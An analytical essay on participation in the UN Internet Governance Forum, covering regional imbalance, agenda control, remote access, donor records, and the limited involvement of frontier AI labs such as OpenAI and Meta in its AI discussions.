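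Africa's share barely changed between the two meetings, at 11% in one and 14% in the other, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live there. This is better evidence of a lasting imbalance than the Western share, which can triple when the host changes.

The IGF reports that over 70% of participants in 2025 came from developed countries, based on the UN's Human Development Index. For 2024, it reported that over 65% came from countries with "very high and high" human development, a much wider category that includes China and Brazil and covers more than half of the world's population. If the IGF used the same cut-off in 2025, participation was tilted towards better-off countries, but much less steeply than "70% developed" suggests.

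The IGF also seems to have swapped two labels in its charts, which show companies making up 10% of participants from developed countries and 23% of those from developing countries. If 70% of participants came from developed countries, companies' overall share would be about 14%, not the 19% given. Reversing the labels produces 19%, and would mean that companies' share of participants was more than twice as large for developed countries as for developing ones.

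None of these categories shows what participants could afford. A Nigerian employee of a multinational and a Nigerian volunteer at a digital rights group both count as African participants, but only the employee is likely to have an employer who pays for the flight.

### Who decides what the meeting is about

Control of the agenda matters more than attendance for AI, because it determines which harms and risks the Forum examines. It is also the aspect of participation that the IGF measures least. The April expert meeting suggested mapping how many speaking roles people have, how often they speak and how diverse the speakers are, to help bring in new speakers. Until the Forum has such a record, nobody can say with much confidence whether the same well-funded organisations fill the panels each year.

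The 40-member MAG is supposed to balance the programme, but it does not control all of it. Media Rights Agenda's *Internet Governance Forum Secretariat Issues Call for Session Proposals for 2026 IGF* notes that some session formats have separate selection criteria. Workshops, which the MAG evaluates, made up 91 of 307 sessions in Riyadh and only 52 of 262 in Lillestrøm. APC, the civil society network, wrote in its feedback on the 2025 meeting that organisers had given little or no warning of the cut. APC supported fewer sessions but wanted the MAG and the community to have more influence over the high-level track and the open forums.

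Money probably buys the most influence through hosting. Host countries organise ministerial events on the day before the main programme and help shape the high-level sessions that ministers and chief executives attend. Only governments that can afford to host get this opportunity. The donor records do not show that anyone has bought a place on the programme by contributing to the Trust Fund.

Insiders had another advantage in 2025, because the Secretary-General appointed that year's MAG entirely from former members of the MAG and WGIG. The IGF Secretariat defends this as an exceptional step to maintain continuity when there was little time to prepare and the Forum's mandate was under review. The choice was reasonable in the circumstances, and the group had as many women as men, but it meant that nobody new to the process helped to plan the programme.

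Participation also takes time. The MAG and its working groups met more than twenty times in 2025, and the secretariat supported over 100 other open online meetings. A ministry or a large company can make following these meetings part of somebody's job, but in a small organisation every call takes an employee away from other work.

### Visas, languages and video links

Defenders of the Forum can point out that people can take part without travelling. More than 6,000 of the roughly 9,400 participants in 2025 joined online, and 33 remote hubs, about three-quarters of them in Africa, gave an estimated 1,700 people a place to take part together. Remote participation also helps people who cannot get a visa, a problem that travel grants do not solve. APC reported that many people could not get visa appointments for the Schengen area, the European travel zone that includes Norway, in time for the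 meeting.

In its feedback to the IGF, the Bangladesh Women Internet Governance Forum, one of the local forums, praised the online meeting's lower costs and the space given to remote speakers on panels. It also described awkward time zones, unreliable connections, and sessions in which people in the room got more attention. Remote participants missed the informal conversations where people often find allies or learn a government's actual position.

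Online participation also helps least in the countries where exclusion is worst. Ermert cites International Telecommunication Union figures that put the share of people online at 94% in the richest countries and 23% in the poorest. A video link is also of little use to a ministry with no staff free to follow AI policy. The April expert meeting listed institutional capacity as a barrier, along with travel, interpretation and connectivity.

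In 2025, 130 people received travel support, fewer than 4% of those on site. The fund's whole travel budget would have come to about $2,900 for each of them, but it probably also paid for staff travel. Chafic Chaya of the Lebanon IGF said at the April webinar that meaningful participation takes training, financial support and trust built over time. David Souter asked how the Forum could encourage governments with few resources to come, and argued that it has to show them enough value to justify the effort. More grants would help with the costs Chaya describes, but they would not show those governments that the Forum is worth attending.

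The 177 national, regional and youth forums are a better answer to the problem of distance, since people can discuss AI in their own language and without a visa. But they have little money, and the IGF gave grants to 11 of them in 2025. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #222 IGF Support Association* summarises a session on their finances, where participants said that reliance on volunteers makes many of the forums institutionally fragile and that they struggle to explain their value to funders. IGFSA (2026), an association that raises money for these forums, called ICANN's direct contributions "vital" to many of them. The forums also run few sessions in the global programme. In Lillestrøm they ran one main session and three collaborative ones out of 262.

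The IGF does record some concerns from outside the rich countries. At PNAI's session in Lillestrøm, participants from Africa and Latin America warned that AI was worsening historical injustices, and the IGF included the warning in its summary of the meeting. However, Vinayak Bharadwaj, a youth representative from Asia-Pacific, complained at the April webinar that young people had no explicit part in discussions of AI governance and that regional and youth initiatives lacked money.

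The strongest defence of the Forum's record on participation is that the alternatives are less open or less likely to last. The G7, which wrote the Hiroshima code, consists of seven rich democracies and the European Union, and the UN's Scientific Panel has only 40 seats. Other open meetings can disappear quickly, and a statement on the IGF's website cites the cancellation of RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology, as a warning. A small digital rights group in Malawi has no seat at the G7 and may never get to an IGF meeting in Europe, but it can join PNAI's mailing list and speak on its calls.

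## The small part played by the leading AI companies

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decide how to train the most capable AI models, which tests to run on them and when to release them. Critics argue that nobody can govern AI without these frontier labs, and that the labs barely take part in the IGF. If the critics are right, people at the Forum are discussing AI largely without the companies that make the most important decisions about it.

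A company can take part in the forum by sending staff to listen, putting someone on a panel or donating money. It can also tell outsiders something they did not know, such as the results of a safety test, or accept a commitment that others can hold it to. Disclosures and commitments would do much more to help anyone govern the company, though attendance, speeches and donations are easier to count.

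### What OpenAI and Meta said in 2025

OpenAI did take part in the 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, where Sandro Gianella gave one of four opening speeches in a session on AI and the future of work. Gianella leads the company's policy team for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 HL Session III* (2025).

Most of the speech, which appears in Digital Watch's *High Level Session 3* (2025), was about the benefits of AI. Gianella described vaccine work with Moderna and Sanofi, a conservation tool for a Brazilian university, and chatbots that had cut the cost of advising farmers a hundredfold. He argued that AI was automating tasks rather than whole jobs, and urged governments to spend more on science education and retraining. On safety, he mentioned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company monitors and reduces the risks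 from its models, and its system cards, which describe how particular models behave. OpenAI had already published both, and the speech contained no new test results or commitments.

Chris Yiu of Meta spoke next, mainly about Llama, a family of AI models that anyone can download. He argued that releasing models this way was good for the world. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another panelist, replied that Meta "cannot prioritise what's good for the world" because a for-profit company has to put its shareholders first. Gordon-Levitt also objected that AI companies train their models on people's work without permission or payment. According to Digital Watch, the industry speakers did not respond directly to the complaint about payment.

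At a main session on AI governance later that morning, Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of privacy policy, said there was "no lack of governance" in AI (Digital Watch, *Main Session 2*, 2025). Claybaugh argued that people still disagreed about what the risks were and how to measure them, that the EU was reconsidering its AI Act, and that it was time to discuss opportunities as well. Jhalak Kakkar, who runs the Centre for Communication Governance in New Delhi, answered that innovation and regulation have to go together. Kakkar argued that if nobody understands the risks yet, that is a reason to start assessing AI's effects on society now.

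When a moderator pressed the point, Claybaugh said that many of the harms people worry about, such as misinformation, are older than generative AI and already have laws to deal with them. Claybaugh wanted governments to check whether those laws still worked rather than regulate the technology itself. Kakkar agreed that this was worth checking but pointed out that competition law had already proved inadequate for internet platforms.

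This is roughly what the Forum's defenders hope for. A company explained publicly what it wanted from governments, and an informed critic could challenge it. But Claybaugh was arguing for a policy position and revealed little about how Meta's models had performed in safety tests.

### Gaps in the record

Keyword searches for OpenAI in 2025, and for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft in 2026, found Gianella and no other speaker from the three labs. This is only weak evidence that the labs were absent. The searches did not cover Elon Musk's xAI or the 2023 and 2024 programmes. Omitting 2023 matters most, because AI labs had good reason to attend that year's meeting in Kyoto while Japan was leading the G7's work on a code of conduct for them. The searches also could not check the session details in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 Schedule* (2026), which lists 359 sessions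 for Nairobi.

Older technology companies are easier to find. Digital Watch's *Opening Ceremony* (2025) lists TikTok's head of safety and public policy, Lisa Hayes, among the speakers. Microsoft employees appear in two proposals in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 received Open Forum proposals* (2025), one from the Red Cross about protective emblems in modern warfare and the other from the International Criminal Court's prosecutor about crimes that cyber operations make possible. Microsoft is a major AI developer, but neither proposal is about how it builds AI.

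Figures for the "private sector" also do not show how much the leading AI companies take part. Businesses sent 49 of the 246 suggestions in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 Proposed Issues*, but that category can include anything from a one-person consultancy to Google.

Google's best-known link with the Forum is Vint Cerf, a vice-president at the company who helped design the internet's basic protocols. He became the first chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel in 2022. His appointment gave the Forum a famous advocate with access to senior people, but it did not commit Google DeepMind to anything or give the Forum information about DeepMind's models.

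Whether the critics are right depends on which companies they mean. Google, Meta and Microsoft have been involved with the Forum for years, mostly as internet companies. In the available record for 2025 and 2026, the only participant from the specialist AI labs is an OpenAI policy executive, who took part in one session.

### Company donations

The donor table, which the IGF last updated on 2 February 2026, shows a similar pattern.

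| Company | Total since 2006 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, listed as Facebook | $310,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Google | $150,000 | $100,000 | None |
| Microsoft | $150,000 | $10,000 | None |
| Amazon | $40,000 | None | None |
| TikTok | $17,864 | None | $17,864 |
| OpenAI | None | None | None |
| Anthropic | None | None | None |

Donors that the IGF labels as private sector gave about $33,000 in 2025, all of it from TikTok and the telephone company AT&T. AT&T has given more over the years than any of the AI developers.

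The detailed table has separate rows for Facebook and Meta, two names for the same company. The Meta row repeats the Facebook amounts in the same order, each one year earlier, and leaves out only the last. The IGF's overview of donors lists only Facebook, so the Meta row is probably a mistake. If so, the yearly totals, which include both rows, overstate contributions between 2016 and 2022 by a total of $260,000.

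Companies may also give more than these figures show. The $500,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2025 is listed under "Other", as is $100,000 from a fund named after Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt. Neither entry shows that a company supplied the money. But the fundraising association IGFSA stated in June 2026 that it acts as fiscal agent for some "substantial contributions" from the private sector, which means it handles the money for the donors. A lab could therefore have contributed without being named in the table.

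### Where the labs go instead

The leading AI labs take part in other meetings that cannot bind them, so the Forum's lack of binding decisions does not by itself explain their small role there. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks, including the point at which a risk would become intolerable. The promise was voluntary, but the frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A week before the Paris summit, Meta published the framework it had promised in Seoul, and Claybaugh cited it at the IGF in Lillestrøm four months later.

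The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 is another voluntary text. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, but Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The text is weaker than the Seoul one in some ways, since a company can decide for itself that testing is inappropriate. Still, outsiders can ask Anthropic whether it has shared an alert, whereas Gianella's speech at the IGF gave them nothing comparable to check.

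Host governments at the summits ask particular companies to sign a text, but IGF hosts do not. The Tunis Agenda does not seem to prevent this at the IGF, where a host country could invite labs to sign a voluntary commitment without making it a decision of the Forum. However, small groups usually draft such texts before the meeting, so most IGF participants would have little say in the wording.

The audience probably also helps explain the companies' small part in the IGF. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all due at the G7 summit in France in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).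 In the same speech, he warned that the industry must not accept too much risk because of AI's benefits (Digital Journal, 2026, *At UN, OpenAI's Altman calls 'for extreme care' in AI*). Labs evidently don't avoid the UN as such, but their chief executives have limited time, and a meeting with heads of government is a better use of it than an IGF workshop.

The Forum's agenda gives the leading AI companies little reason to take part. The themes of its Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) in 2023 and 2024 did not include testing the most capable models, so a safety researcher at Anthropic would have had few obvious sessions to join. The people planning those sessions, in turn, had few lab researchers to suggest better ones.

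### Protection from Washington

American labs may also feel less need to win over foreign governments when their own government defends them. Jennifer Bachus, then acting head of the US State Department's cyberspace and digital policy bureau, sat on the same panel as Gianella and Yiu. According to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, *High Level Session 3 Sustainable digital growth* (2025), she complained of reports that foreign governments, some in Europe, might "tighten the screws" on American technology companies, and said "we will not accept that". She wanted other countries to adopt deregulatory policies and warned them against working with authoritarian governments that steal AI or use it for surveillance.

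Ralf Peter Reimann of WACC Europe, a communication rights group, attended the meeting and took Bachus to mean that foreign governments should not regulate American technology companies at all (Reimann, 2025, *Which path forward at the crossroads of global internet governance?*). The words Reimann quotes are a little narrower, since Bachus objected to "excessive regulation" and asked for rules that would help AI develop. But a regulator from a small country could understandably take them as a threat.

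This explains less about the labs' absence than it seems to. OpenAI and Meta were on the stage when Bachus spoke, and OpenAI and Anthropic later signed the Paris Call even though the United States did not. Bachus's speech, from June 2025, is also a poor guide to American policy at the end of 2026.

### Would the Forum be better with more labs?

The Internet Governance Project reports one reply to the critics, the hope that companies will follow governments to a permanent IGF. The labs' interest in the G7 suggests that this reasoning is sound. But OpenAI sent a regional policy executive to the session on AI and work, even though the session included a minister from Lesotho and senior officials from Norway, the United States and the European Commission. More officials of that rank would probably attract more company staff at the regional executive's level. Nairobi is the first annual meeting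 since the Forum became permanent, so its list of speakers will be an early test of whether companies follow governments there.

Another reply is that a forum can do useful work on AI without the labs. Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's communications minister, told the session how health workers use AI to find signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays in areas with few radiologists. Moorosi also described a local app that diagnoses crop diseases from farmers' photographs. Its developers struggle to earn money from it and to get accurate weather data. Many of the farmers and patients who might benefit have no internet access. In the main session, a participant from the Mexican digital rights group R3D raised the environmental harm caused by data centres and by extracting resources for them. Frontier labs are unlikely to know more about these problems than the people who live with them, and governments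 could act on several of the problems without a lab's permission.

This reply is convincing on how people use AI and how it affects them, but much weaker on what happens before a model's release. A health ministry can test whether an X-ray tool works in its own clinics, but it cannot find out from the outside whether a lab's unreleased model helps people make weapons, or whether the lab ignored a warning from its own staff. The critics are right that a discussion of these questions without the labs misses a great deal, unless regulators or independent testers with access to the models can take the labs' place.

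Some of the Forum's users worry instead that large companies already have too much influence over digital policy. The session on work partly supports this concern. Two of the four opening speakers came from companies, and both used part of their time to promote their products. Gianella advertised OpenAI's training courses, and Yiu showed the audience a code for trying Meta's models. Moorosi did not speak until the panel began. If more labs came on the same terms, the Forum could get more company speeches without getting better information.

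How the companies take part matters more than how many attend. The MAG could ask labs to send people who test models, as well as policy staff, and could give the labs written questions a few weeks before the meeting. The IGF could then publish the answers, including any refusals, and give critics as much speaking time as the companies. A large donation would be a poor substitute. A gift of $500,000 from one lab would cover about a quarter of the Trust Fund's 2025 spending and give the organisers a reason to go easy on that lab.
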